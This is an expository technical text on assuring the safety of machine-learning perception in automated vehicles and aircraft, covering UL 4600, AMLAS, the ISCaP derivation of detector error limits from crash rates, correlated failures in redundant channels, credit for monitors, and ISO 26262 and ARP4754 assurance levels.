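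UL 4600 standardizes how a company argues that its car is safe, not how it builds the car. "We're not standardizing the product," Philip Koopman, an engineer who contributed much of the text, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

The claim is about an "item", which includes the car and, according to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023, third edition), any infrastructure, services and support processes on which safety may depend. For the map car, this would include the service that updates the map.

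As Koopman and Widen summarize the definitions, an item is safe if its risk after mitigation is acceptable by the standard set in its safety case. The losses that count towards the risk include injury, death, and damage to property and the environment. Because the definition concerns risk after mitigation, the central safety claim includes the effect of any monitor or fallback.

It is also about total risk. Koopman and Widen write that under ISO 26262, carmakers usually identify hazards, then analyse and reduce each one until it is acceptable on its own. Nothing explicitly requires them to assess the combined risk. An example shows why this matters, using invented figures for the monitor car's serious crashes per 100 million kilometres with and without its fog monitor.

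| Cause of the crash | With the monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed sign in clear weather | 2 | 2 |
| Missed sign in fog | 1 | 6 |
| Stop for a sign that isn't there | 1 | 1 |
| Unnecessary stop triggered by the monitor | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 9 |

Both versions pass if the company accepts up to six crashes from any single cause, but only the car with the monitor passes if the limit is six in total. The total includes crashes the monitor causes, which a team that looked only at missed signs would overlook.

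Koopman and Widen note that UL 4600 grades this sum of risks as "highly recommended", one of four grades and below "mandatory" and "required". Adding up risks can also hide harm to particular groups, since a car could have fewer crashes overall than human drivers do and still injure more children getting off school buses. Koopman and Widen argue that a lower net risk than a human driver's isn't enough for acceptable safety, partly because a vehicle can shift risk from one group of people to another.

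A larger weakness is that someone has to choose the limit of six. UL states that UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass/fail criteria. The company that writes the safety case decides what "safe" means and must then show that its vehicle meets that definition, so two robotaxi companies could both conform while accepting quite different numbers of crashes. An independent assessor reviews the safety case, but Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that the assessor need not come from outside the company and mostly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. The company doesn't have to publish the safety case.

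### The prompts on perception

Most of the standard's detail is in its prompts, which list what a safety case must address or should consider. The 2023 edition describes these lists as non-exhaustive, and design teams are expected to add whatever their vehicle and ODD call for. It also describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case.

UL 4600 has separate clauses for sensing, perception and machine learning. For example, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which examined the draft, a company has to claim that its perception performs acceptably and support the claim with at least the rates at which it misses objects and reports objects that aren't there. The company may add other relevant metrics. The standard doesn't prescribe how to run the tests.

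For the stop-sign car, the two required rates correspond to the AMLAS limits of 95% and 1%. Mean average precision could be an additional metric but couldn't replace them, because it doesn't show either rate. The clause sets no figure equivalent to the 95%, and the company has to justify the figure it uses from the risk of the whole item. AMLAS gives a step-by-step way to do this for one component, and Hawkins and colleagues expect users to follow wider standards for autonomous vehicles alongside it. A company could therefore put an AMLAS case for its detector inside a UL 4600 case for its car. Developers also combine UL 4600 with other vehicle standards. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026), for example, combines it with ISO 5083.

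### Fallbacks and human drivers

UL 4600 assumes that nobody supervises the drive, so the vehicle can't count on a person to take over when something fails. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists fallback performance among the subjects that the standard's safety arguments cover. Under the scope of the 2023 edition of UL 4600, the argument has to cover travel from one well-defined state to another without human intervention. A car that stops in the middle of a junction because of thick fog may have avoided missing a sign, but the company still has to show that stopping there was acceptably safe.

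Continuing in a degraded mode raises the same problem. If the car loses its camera and drives on at 20 km/h with lidar alone, it can't read a stop sign, because lidar measures shapes and distances. The safety case would have to show how the car deals with signs until it stops, perhaps by using the map and a route without temporary roadworks. If the fallback depends on staff in a control room, the item also includes the control room and its data connection.

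Koopman and Widen explain that leaving the ODD needs particular attention because a driverless car has to keep itself within its limits, which includes refusing a trip that would begin outside its ODD. With ordinary machines, engineers often leave this to the operator, as when a pilot avoids a storm. A safety case that covers only driving inside the ODD would also leave out the minutes when fog closes in.

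Under AMLAS, engineers can set lower requirements for a detector because a driver is watching the road. UL 4600 does not cover how well human drivers supervise the car or take back control, although it generally covers the car's part in the handover. The standard is therefore a poor fit for the driver-assistance systems in most cars on sale today, where the driver is the main safeguard.

### A detector without a car

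Under ISO 26262, a supplier can develop a detector as an "element out of context", without knowing which cars will use it. The supplier documents its assumptions about what the vehicle will require of the detector, and each carmaker must check whether those assumptions hold for its own car. As Koopman and Widen summarize it, the ISO 26262 definition of a safety case covers elements as well as complete items.

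UL 4600 defines a safety case as an argument about a system in a given application and environment, and it defines safety at the level of the item. By those definitions, a stop-sign detector on its own can't be safe or unsafe. The supplier's tests could still serve as evidence in a carmaker's safety case, together with the assumptions behind them, such as the camera, the maximum speed and the behavior in fog. The carmaker would have to show that each assumption is true of its vehicle and include the detector's remaining errors in the total risk.

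The scoping stage of AMLAS requires a description of the vehicle and its surroundings, so a supplier would have to assume a plausible car, and the resulting safety claim would hold only for cars like it.

### Removing the monitor

The difference between the two arguments is clearest in the monitor car. Suppose its engineers relied on the fog monitor and wrote requirements for the detector only up to the fog level at which the monitor stops the car. A colleague then removes the monitor, perhaps because passengers complained about unnecessary stops.

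In the AMLAS case, everything about the network is still true, including its training data, its test results and the fact that it meets its machine-learning requirements. Even the top claim is still literally true, because the detector satisfies the listed requirements, but those requirements were for a different car. The description of the vehicle is now false, and so is the assumption that the detector has the right requirements.

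The AMLAS argument also fails in its claim that the assurance process will manage violations of the deployment assumptions during operation, because nothing in the car responds when the fog gets too thick. This claim supports the part of the argument on deployment, which helps to support the top claim, so the detector's safety case as a whole no longer holds. To repair it, the engineers would have to return to the scoping stage and require the detector to work in thick fog, but the tests suggest that it wouldn't.

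In the UL 4600 case, the top claim is false because, with the invented numbers above, the total risk rises from five crashes to nine, past the limit of six. Any lower claim about the car's response to fog is also false. The measured rate of missed signs may rise even though the network hasn't changed, because the car now drives in fog that used to make it stop. UL 4600 doesn't prescribe the layout of a safety case, so where these claims appear in the document depends on the company.

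Under either method, someone who checked only the detector's test reports after the change would find nothing wrong. UL 4600 includes the vehicle evidence that would reveal the problem in the same argument, while AMLAS leaves most of it to another document, such as a SACE safety case. Neither argument is updated automatically, so an engineer still has to notice that it includes the removed part.

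The result would be different if the engineers had installed the monitor without relying on it. They would have shown that the detector works in thick fog, or that the total risk is acceptable without the monitor. Both arguments would then still hold if the monitor were removed, although the car might well become more dangerous. A safety case only has to include the safeguards its claims depend on.

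### When the list of hazards is wrong

Both methods start from a list of the system's hazards. If a hazard is missing from the list, no requirement or test covers it, and the estimate of total risk leaves it out. For example, the list might omit a maintenance truck carrying an upright stop sign on its back. The sign is real, within 80 metres and on the car's planned path, so a detector that reports it in every frame fully meets its requirement. That detection makes the car brake hard on a motorway.

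AMLAS leaves the job of identifying hazards to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. They are supposed to talk to the machine-learning developers so that neither group makes assumptions that would invalidate the safety case, but AMLAS provides no way to check whether the list of hazards is complete. The first edition of UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) requires a log of hazards but accepts any reasonable way of compiling it.

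UL 4600's prompts list cases that a team might not think of, including unusual features of the ODD, so a new company can benefit from the experience of engineers who have seen such cases. But the prompts can include only cases that somebody has already thought of. Under ISO 21448, engineers search for dangerous scenarios that they don't yet know about and keep reducing their number. Koopman and Widen write that this approach still relies on the assumption that the specifications can become complete enough before the vehicle goes into service.

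A company can also keep checking the argument after the vehicle is on the road. Edge Case Research (2020), which helped UL develop the standard, recommends safety performance indicators, which are measurements that test whether the assumptions in a safety case are true. If the case assumes one false stop per 10,000 kilometres and the cars make five, the company has to find the cause and correct the design or the argument. Offline monitoring in AMLAS has the same purpose, and in the prostate cancer system it helped the clinical team find a hazard that the designers had missed.

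But an indicator measures only what someone decided to measure. Koopman and Widen count 74 fire department reports of robotaxis getting in the way of emergency crews in San Francisco. In many of these cases the car had stopped because it couldn't handle the situation, which a company might well record as a successful fallback.

Maturity scales have the same problem. A team that overlooked the truck with the stop sign would also leave it out of the tests behind its score, and the maturity level wouldn't show the gap. A safety case at least includes a written hazard log, so a reviewer who has seen such a truck can point out that the log omits it.

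## Deriving a component's error limit from a crash rate

A safety case for a car has to show that crashes stay within a limit, but a test of a detector measures how many objects it finds. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, showed that published safety cases didn't connect the two. One template they examined includes sample claims that the car averages at most 89 crashes per million miles and that a detector called YOLOv3 finds the traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't show whether 87% is good enough to meet the crash limit.

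Salay and colleagues proposed the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP) as a template for the missing part of the argument. Each step in the template is a probability calculation, so a team needs test results and engineering judgement only to supply the numbers at the bottom level. Engineers can use the template to derive an error limit for the detector from a crash limit, or to estimate crashes from measured errors.

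### Dividing up the crash limit

Most detection errors, such as missing a parked car in a side street, are harmless. An error contributes to a crash only as part of what Salay and colleagues call a hazardous misperception pattern. This is a scenario in which the wrong behaviour would cause a crash, combined with the sequence of errors that would cause that behaviour. For example, while the car waits to turn left, the detector may miss an approaching car in enough frames for the planner to treat the road as clear. Engineers take the scenarios from the vehicle's hazard analysis and use physics, simulation and fault analysis to work out which error sequences are dangerous.

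The crash limit then becomes a budget that engineers divide between the patterns. For each pattern they multiply three numbers:

- exposure, or how often the scenario occurs
- the misperception rate, or how often the component produces a dangerous sequence of errors in that scenario
- the crash rate, or how often such a sequence ends in a crash

They define the patterns so that they don't overlap, which allows them to add up the products:

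crashes caused by the component ≤ residual + sum over all patterns of (exposure × misperception rate × crash rate)

The residual covers crashes that fit none of the patterns. Salay and colleagues suggest that a team could build its patterns from a US government list of pre-crash scenarios, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, and base the residual on the other 0.6%. But this assumes that automated cars crash in the same kinds of situations as human drivers. An automated car might brake on a motorway for a stop sign on the back of a truck, which few human drivers would do.

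Dangerous sequences are rare, so counting them directly would take a lot of driving. ISCaP therefore splits the misperception rate by perception conditions, such as rain, low light or an unusual car colour, which make errors more likely without changing how the car drives. Engineers estimate the rate in each condition, multiply it by the condition's frequency and add up the results. The frequencies can come from weather records or vehicle sales figures.

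The last step is to convert sequences into single frames, because testers can score frames. The resulting metric counts only errors that belong to a dangerous pattern, on frames from the relevant scenario and condition. Missing the parked car in the side street would lower a detector's recall, the share of real objects it finds, but wouldn't affect this metric. The team has to measure these frame-level numbers again if it retrains the detector, but the rest of the argument stays the same.

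### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues worked through one pattern for PointPillars, a detector that finds objects in lidar data. Their car drives at up to 40 km/h in a small German city, in clear summer daylight. The danger is that the detector misses a stopped car ahead and the planner stops braking.

The tracker complicates this because it drops an object only after the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. The researchers found by analysis and simulation that the shortest interruption in braking that could cause a collision lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames at ten frames a second. A collision therefore requires the detector to miss the stopped car in at least 14 of the approach's frames, which number at most 55. They count any 14 misses as enough for a collision, consecutive or not, so they include some harmless sequences.

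The researchers tested the detector on frames with a car directly ahead, taken from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. They treated crowded scenes as a separate condition because they expected more misses there.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured share of frames with a miss | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Same share with a margin for sampling error | 6.7% | 11.0% |
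| Probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper limit on the share of such scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

The probabilities, weighted by how common each scene is, add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches. For exposure, the researchers assumed a stopped car at every intersection, with 500 metres between intersections. They set the crash rate to 1, as if every dangerous sequence ended in a crash. The product is 2.20 × 10⁻⁷ per frame.

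If approaches occur every 500 metres, one crash in 10,000 approaches is one crash per 5,000 kilometres, or about 320 per million miles. This rate comes from a single pattern and is more than three times the sample limit of 89. The estimate is a deliberately pessimistic upper limit, so the real rate could be far lower. Salay and colleagues didn't set a crash target or a value for the residual, so the case study demonstrates the method but doesn't establish that the detector is safe enough.

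The estimate is weakest for crowded scenes, which contribute almost 90% of the total even though the detector missed a smaller share of cars there. Their contribution is large because three misses in a sample of only 67 frames leave a wide margin for error. If the team had tested 1,479 crowded frames and found the same share of misses, the total would have fallen to about a ninth of its value. Recording more crowded streets would therefore improve the estimate a lot without any change to the detector.

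### Where safeguards could earn credit

Engineers could account for a safeguard outside the detector by lowering the crash rate. If the car also has a radar that triggers emergency braking and prevents nine in ten of these collisions, they could set the crash rate to 0.1 instead of 1. The same crash limit would then allow ten times as many dangerous sequences. The 0.1 would have to reflect how well the radar works when the lidar detector has already failed, which may be worse than its usual performance.

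Even a tenfold credit wouldn't relax the detector's requirement by much in this example. A limit of one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches allows the detector to miss the car in about 8.2% of frames, and a limit of one in 1,000 allows about 10.2%. The probability of 14 misses rises so steeply with the miss rate that this small increase makes it ten times higher.

The misperception rate already includes the tracker's benefit. Without the tracker's nine-frame memory, five misses could be enough to cause a crash, and at a miss rate of 6.7%, about 31% of approaches would include at least five misses. The benefit of driving policy can be counted through exposure, for instance if the car avoids busy roads because its detector performs poorly there.

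ISCaP's derivation assumes that every other component works as designed, so the tracker never drops an object early and the brakes always respond. Salay and colleagues say that engineers can adjust this assumption, for instance by including a failure rate for the camera, but the calculation would then have to include the resulting crashes.

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) reused the stopped-car argument for a camera-based detector in more varied conditions, including snow and darkness. They also set the crash rate to 1, but treated every missed frame as hazardous instead of requiring 14. With a miss rate of about 23%, their upper limit was 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame. At ten frames a second, that would allow 18 crashes an hour, which is far too loose to support a safety claim.

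The calculation excludes from the ODD two groups of conditions in which the detector was unreliable, one of them city streets on clear nights with poor visibility. It assumes that another monitor would recognize these conditions and prevent the system from operating. In effect, it leaves out the risk that the monitor fails to recognize them.

### When the misses come together

The step from frames to sequences assumes that misses in different frames are independent. Salay and colleagues consider this appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones, because a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If the detector always missed one in every 10,000 stopped cars, that alone would add as much risk as the case study found in total. A test with about 1,500 frames would be unlikely to include such a car.

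The two stop-sign detectors that each miss 5% of frames show how much this matters. Suppose the car passes 500 signs per 1,000 miles, as before, and stops if the detector reports the sign in at least six of 12 frames.

| | Misses 5% of each sign's frames at random | Misses one sign in twenty in every frame |
|---|---|---|
| Recall over all frames | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of driving past a given sign | About 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20 |
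| Signs missed on the road | One in about 4 million miles | One every 40 miles |

The limit given earlier for the car was one missed sign in 500. A detector that finds 499 of 500 signs in every frame where they appear, but never detects the other one, would reach that limit even though its recall over all frames is 99.8%. So a team can't derive a safe limit for recall without knowing how the misses cluster.

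To be 95% confident that the car misses fewer than one sign in 500, a team would need to test about 1,500 different signs without missing any. Testing more frames of the same signs wouldn't help much, because twelve frames of each would give 18,000 images but still only 1,500 independent tests.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, applies the same six-of-twelve rule to an aircraft. A network detects "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis, and the system warns the pilots if the aircraft gets too close to a restricted area. Under the safety assessment, the system may miss a sign in at most one taxi operation in 5,000. If the misses are independent, the network can miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images, and Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin.

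Pai acknowledges that the misses aren't independent, because successive images from one camera look alike and the network always gives the same answer for the same image. Pai argues that engineers can still use the independence assumption to set requirements, but not to verify that a finished system meets them. If a network detected 90% of signs in every image and the other 10% in none, it would meet the 10% requirement for images but miss signs 500 times as often as the safety assessment allows. To verify the limit on missed signs with 95% confidence, a team would have to test it directly, on about 15,000 separate approaches without a miss.

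The limit of one in 5,000 includes credit for the pilots. They are the main safeguard because they look out for the signs themselves, so the safety assessment rates a missing warning as a minor failure. A driverless vehicle using the same network would need a stricter limit because it has no pilot to see a sign the network misses.

### A lane detector with an accuracy of 0.889

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, started from a much stricter limit. Their system keeps a car centred in its lane on a US highway at 31 metres per second, or about 112 km/h, using a network that detects lane markings. They derived its requirements in three steps:

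1. The car may leave the safe part of the road with a probability of less than 10⁻⁸ per hour.
2. The estimate of the car's sideways position may be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames with a probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.
3. The network must have an accuracy of at least 0.889, a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995. Precision is the share of its detections that are real.

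The second step counts consecutive frames, so it accounts for clustering, which overall recall does not. For the third step, Shahbeigi and colleagues assumed that errors in successive frames reinforce one another. They calculated that the network could be wrong in at most 2.7% of cases (an accuracy of 0.973).

They then lowered the required accuracy to 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors. They said they had balanced the calculated figure against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results". This gives credit for safeguards without naming them or saying how much each one contributes. They also leave the full derivation to later work, so a reader can trace which requirement comes from which but can't check the numbers. In ISCaP, the team would have to state the credit as a number, such as a crash rate below 1, and a reviewer could ask for evidence.

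Shahbeigi and colleagues also recognize that no error limit can cover failures that happen every time a certain condition occurs. For example, a network might fail on every road marking of a certain type until somebody fixes the problem. They require developers to eliminate such failures, and to repeat the safety process if validation reveals one that can be reproduced.

### The same failure at different speeds

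Basic ISCaP treats all crashes as equally severe, although Salay and colleagues suggest making a parallel argument for each level of severity. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) includes speed and severity in a model of a whole drive. The modelled car moves at random between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection, whether it is driving faster than 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and whether a hazard requires it to brake. The researchers used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often cars move between these states.

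They first gave the car a perfect driving policy, one that always responds correctly to a hazard it detects in time, and then made perception overlook one hazard in 1,000. After 9,100 hours, roughly a year of nonstop driving, the probability of a serious accident was 0.1% and that of a minor one was 0.12%.

The outcome depended on the car's speed and location when perception failed. Failures while braking from high speed led only to serious accidents and failures while braking at low speed led only to minor ones, partly because the model classifies accidents by speed. The comparison between locations is more informative. At high speed, the same failure rate was more dangerous on open road than at intersections, while at low speed intersections were worse. Popov and colleagues conclude that developers should first improve perception for fast driving on open roads. A single error limit for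 all conditions would be stricter than necessary in some or too lax in others.

Failures of the driving policy, which in this model includes the safety monitors, had a larger effect. With perfect perception and a policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵, the probability of a serious accident over the same period was 1.2%. This doesn't necessarily mean perception matters less, because perception failures are measured as a probability per hazard and policy failures as a rate over time, so the two aren't directly comparable. The perception experiment also assumed that the car always detects a missed hazard after a short delay, set to average between 0.8 and 2.9 seconds depending on the state, and that no accident happens before then. It therefore doesn't cover a stopped car that the detector always misses.

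### Numbers that nobody can measure yet

A derived limit is only as reliable as its inputs, and some of these are very hard to obtain. Popov and colleagues had no suitable data on how often a hazard leads to an accident even though the car detected it in time, so they tried a range of plausible values. This shows how much the result depends on that frequency, but the frequency itself remains unknown.

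Rare perception failures are difficult for the same reason. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains that nobody can rule out a perception component occasionally missing an object altogether, and that estimating how often a reliable component fails takes large amounts of data. Missing an object usually has the worst consequences, because the car may not brake at all.

More driving would eventually provide the data but make the derivation less useful. Popov and colleagues point out that once a fleet has driven enough to measure its accident rate precisely, the accident count gives a narrower estimate than their model would with the same data, provided traffic stays the same. They see the model as mainly useful before that point, when designers are deciding how much failure each subsystem may contribute, or after it, to predict how safe the car would be in another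 country.

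## Credit for redundancy, monitors and fallbacks: the probability and the rules

In the stopped-car example, engineers could cut the crash rate to a tenth if a separate radar prevented nine in ten of the collisions. The general form of this credit is a short formula:

accident rate = rate of the component's dangerous failures × (1 − coverage)

Coverage is the share of dangerous failures in which a safeguard detects the failure and the vehicle's reaction prevents an accident. At 99% coverage, one dangerous failure in a hundred still ends in an accident.

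The formula is true almost by definition if engineers have measured coverage on the component's own dangerous failures and the safeguard causes no accidents itself. But dangerous failures are rare, so engineers usually have few to measure. They are more likely to know how well the safeguard works in general, for instance that a second channel finds 99% of all stop signs. If they put that figure into the formula, they assume that the two channels fail independently, meaning that the second channel does as well on the signs the detector misses as on any other sign.

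### One foggy sign in a thousand

As an invented example, suppose the detector misses one stop sign in 1,000, and a second channel with its own camera and network misses one in 100. If the failures are independent, both channels miss the same sign ten times in a million. Now suppose that one sign in 1,000 is in fog, that these signs account for a tenth of the detector's misses, and that the second channel misses half of all foggy signs.

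| | Clear weather | Fog | All signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of signs | 99.9% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Detector misses | 0.09% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Second channel misses | 0.95% | 50% | 1% |
| Both miss, per million signs | 9 | 50 | 59 |

The car drives past 59 signs in a million, about six times as many as the simple product suggests, although each channel's overall miss rate is unchanged. The second channel finds 99% of all signs but only 94% of those the detector misses, so the coverage is 94%. Even 59 in a million may be too low, because the table still relies on independence within each kind of weather. If the detector mostly misses signs in the thickest fog, where the second channel is probably also at its worst, the joint miss rate is higher still.

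The simple product can also lead engineers to improve the wrong thing. If they made the second channel perfect in clear weather, its overall miss rate would fall from one in 100 to one in 2,000, and the product would fall to one missed sign in two million. But the car would actually miss 50 signs in a million, hardly fewer than before. If they instead halved the second channel's misses in fog, its overall miss rate would barely change, but the car would miss only 34 signs in a million.

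### Why separately built channels fail together

Software engineers met this problem long before they used learned components, when separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled how programmers tend to introduce faults that make separately written versions fail together. In such models, some demands are more difficult than others, whichever team writes the program. If one version fails on a demand, that demand is probably difficult, so another version is also more likely to fail on it.

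Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different development methods, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, and showed that different methods make joint failures less likely. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the result for two channels, A and B:

probability that both fail = (probability that A fails) × (probability that B fails) + covariance of the two difficulties

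The covariance is positive when the demands that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other. In the fog example it accounts for 49 of the 59 missed signs. If both channels come from the same development method, the same demands are hard for both, and the covariance becomes a variance, which can't be negative. This is Eckhardt and Lee's case, and *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes it as the worst possible one. If the covariance is negative, the pair fails together less often than independent channels would. That requires each channel to be strong where the other is weak, for instance a camera that fails mostly at night and a lidar that fails mostly in heavy daytime rain.

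The formula is hard to use because engineers rarely know the covariance for a particular pair of channels. Littlewood and Rushby write that ample evidence shows diverse channels improve reliability in some average sense, but very little shows by how much. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini also found no agreement on the size of the gain.

### A channel that might be perfect

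Littlewood and Rushby found a special case that doesn't require knowing the covariance. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software and was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that its designers might plausibly have claimed it had no design faults.

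Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it never has a critical failure, however long it operates. Since nobody can be certain of this, they work with the probability that the channel is imperfect. Their argument has four steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail.
2. A perfect channel B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
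4. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, so it reveals nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand.

Because of the fourth step, the probability that the system fails is at most the probability that A fails times the probability that B is imperfect. This bound holds even when some demands are difficult, because the third step already assumes that B fails on all of those if it has any fault.

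An assessor's beliefs about the two channels may still be connected. For example, if A fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would also cast doubt on B. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for faults common to both channels:

probability that the system fails ≤ C + (1 − C) × (probability that A fails) × (probability that B is imperfect)

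They suggest one in 100,000 for C, one in 1,000 for A and one in 100 for B. The product of A and B is then also one in 100,000, and adding C makes the total about two in 100,000. If A and B each improved to one in 10,000, their product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000 because of C. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later studied a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

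Few of the safeguards in the imagined stop-sign cars could meet the conditions. The fog monitor is a small network, and hardly anyone would claim that it never fails. Its probability of imperfection is close to 1, so the bound gives almost no credit for it. The map-lookup software might be simple enough to verify, but it could get credit only for permanent signs, and the claim of perfection would have to cover the map data and the car's estimate of its position as well as the code.

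### When the second channel is a monitor

A monitor differs from a second protection channel because it only raises an alarm, and another part of the vehicle then has to respond. Littlewood and Rushby extend their bound to this arrangement:

rate of undetected unsafe failures ≤ M + F × P

Here M is the failure rate of parts that the main channel and the monitor share, such as a camera, F is the failure rate of the main channel, and P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. Suppose the main channel fails once in 10,000 hours, the shared camera fails once in 100,000 hours and P is one in 100. The bound is then 1.1 undetected failures per 100,000 hours, compared with ten for the main channel alone. Reducing P to one in 1,000 would lower the bound only to 1.01, because nearly all the remaining failures come from the camera. The shared part can also be an assumption, as in an Airbus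 fuel system where one mistaken assumption disabled both the pumping and the warning.

The rate of false alarms has a similar bound, and the total risk is the sum of the two rates, each multiplied by the loss from that kind of failure. Littlewood and Rushby consider a P of one in 1,000 low enough to usefully reduce missed failures. But if a false alarm is dangerous, they suggest that the probability of a fault that causes one may have to be as low as one in a million. The requirement is looser if tests show that even a faulty monitor would rarely raise a false alarm.

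They illustrate the danger with American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in 1997. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling faster than that, so the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but its designers had chosen a poor indicator of a fault. The fog monitor has the same weakness, since even software that measured image quality perfectly would miss the half-hidden sign.

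### Splitting an integrity level in a car

Safety standards mostly give credit through levels of rigour instead of probabilities. ISO 26262, the standard on malfunctions in vehicles, assigns each safety requirement an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Requirements with no safety role are labelled QM, for quality management. The level determines how rigorous development has to be (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025, *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*). The standard sets numerical limits on hardware failures at the higher levels. For software, it prescribes methods such as coding guidelines and fault injection but sets no target failure rate.

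If two channels can each meet the same requirement, engineers may split its level between them, which the standard calls decomposition. The second edition, from 2018, allows three splits of a level D requirement:

- D for one channel and QM for the other
- C and A
- B and B

With QM counted as 0 and A to D as 1 to 4, each pair adds up to 4. The split lowers the required development rigour but doesn't change the limits on random hardware failures. The two channels must also be sufficiently independent, so engineers have to check for common causes of failure and for failures that spread from one channel to the other.

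Under ISO 26262, engineers get either the whole split or none of it, depending on whether they judge the channels independent enough. In the fog example, the second channel still catches 94% of the detector's misses, so a probability calculation would give it reduced but substantial credit. The engineers might also overlook fog, because a sign missed in fog isn't a malfunction and falls under ISO 21448 instead. An analysis limited to malfunctions could rule out a shared power supply and a shared computer, conclude that the channels are independent, and leave out the cause of most joint failures.

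If a team uses the split into D and QM and labels a learned component QM, the conventional channel beside it has to meet the whole safety requirement to level D by itself. For the stop-sign car, that channel would have to find the signs without machine learning. The split is still tempting because ISO 26262 has no method for assuring a trained network. Scholz and colleagues note, for example, that the standard doesn't address failures due to inadequate data.

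ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies it to the same stop-sign detector as the AMLAS example. Engineers may reduce the risk from the network's errors by architectural measures, development measures or both. They must then argue that the chosen combination is effective.

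They also have to tell the engineers responsible for the vehicle if the network meets its requirements for only part of its input. For the stop-sign detector, this means reporting the fog level beyond which its score falls below 0.90. The software that prepares the images could act as a safeguard by rejecting a dark or noisy frame and triggering a safe state in the vehicle. Hawkins doesn't calculate how much this would relax the 0.90 requirement, and the requirements he lists from the specification include no formula for it.

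The three documents overlap, and Scholz and colleagues found limited guidance on combining them. They propose putting the requirements of all three into one development process. Some of the researchers work for Infineon, which sells processors for such systems.

### Assurance levels in an aircraft

Aircraft engineers use a comparable scheme, with development assurance levels from A, the strictest, to E. The main guideline is ARP4754, which SAE International last revised in 2023. Level A is for failures that could destroy an aircraft, for which the usual limit is one in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Rushby explain that limit with a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in total. If ten systems each have ten potentially catastrophic failures, and none of them should happen in the fleet's lifetime, each failure can occur only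 about once in a billion hours.

The version of ARP4754 that Littlewood and Rushby describe allowed a Level A system to consist of a Level C main channel and a Level A monitor. A 2010 revision generalized this to sets of independent functions that must all fail before a catastrophe occurs. Either one function must have Level A or two must have Level B, and the others may not fall below Level C. An aircraft designer who adds a Level A monitor to a neural network therefore still needs Level C evidence for the network, whereas in cars one of the two channels can be QM.

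That evidence is hard to produce because DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, covers only conventional programs, as *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) points out. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021 to help fill this gap. A second issue in 2024 extended it to systems in which people and AI work as a team, and in late 2025 EASA began consulting on formal rules. The guidance introduces learning assurance, which means evidence about the data, the training and the resulting model.

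He and Schumann list two objectives from EASA's 2021 guidance that concern safeguards. The first is for the applicant to decide whether the evidence from learning assurance and explainability is sufficient or the system needs "safety risk mitigation", and the second is to put that mitigation in place. EASA therefore uses safeguards to make up for missing evidence, whereas in the credit formula they reduce a known failure rate. Even an excellent network could need mitigation if nobody can show how good it is. He and Schumann's summary doesn't specify how strong a monitor has to be to make up for a given gap in the evidence.

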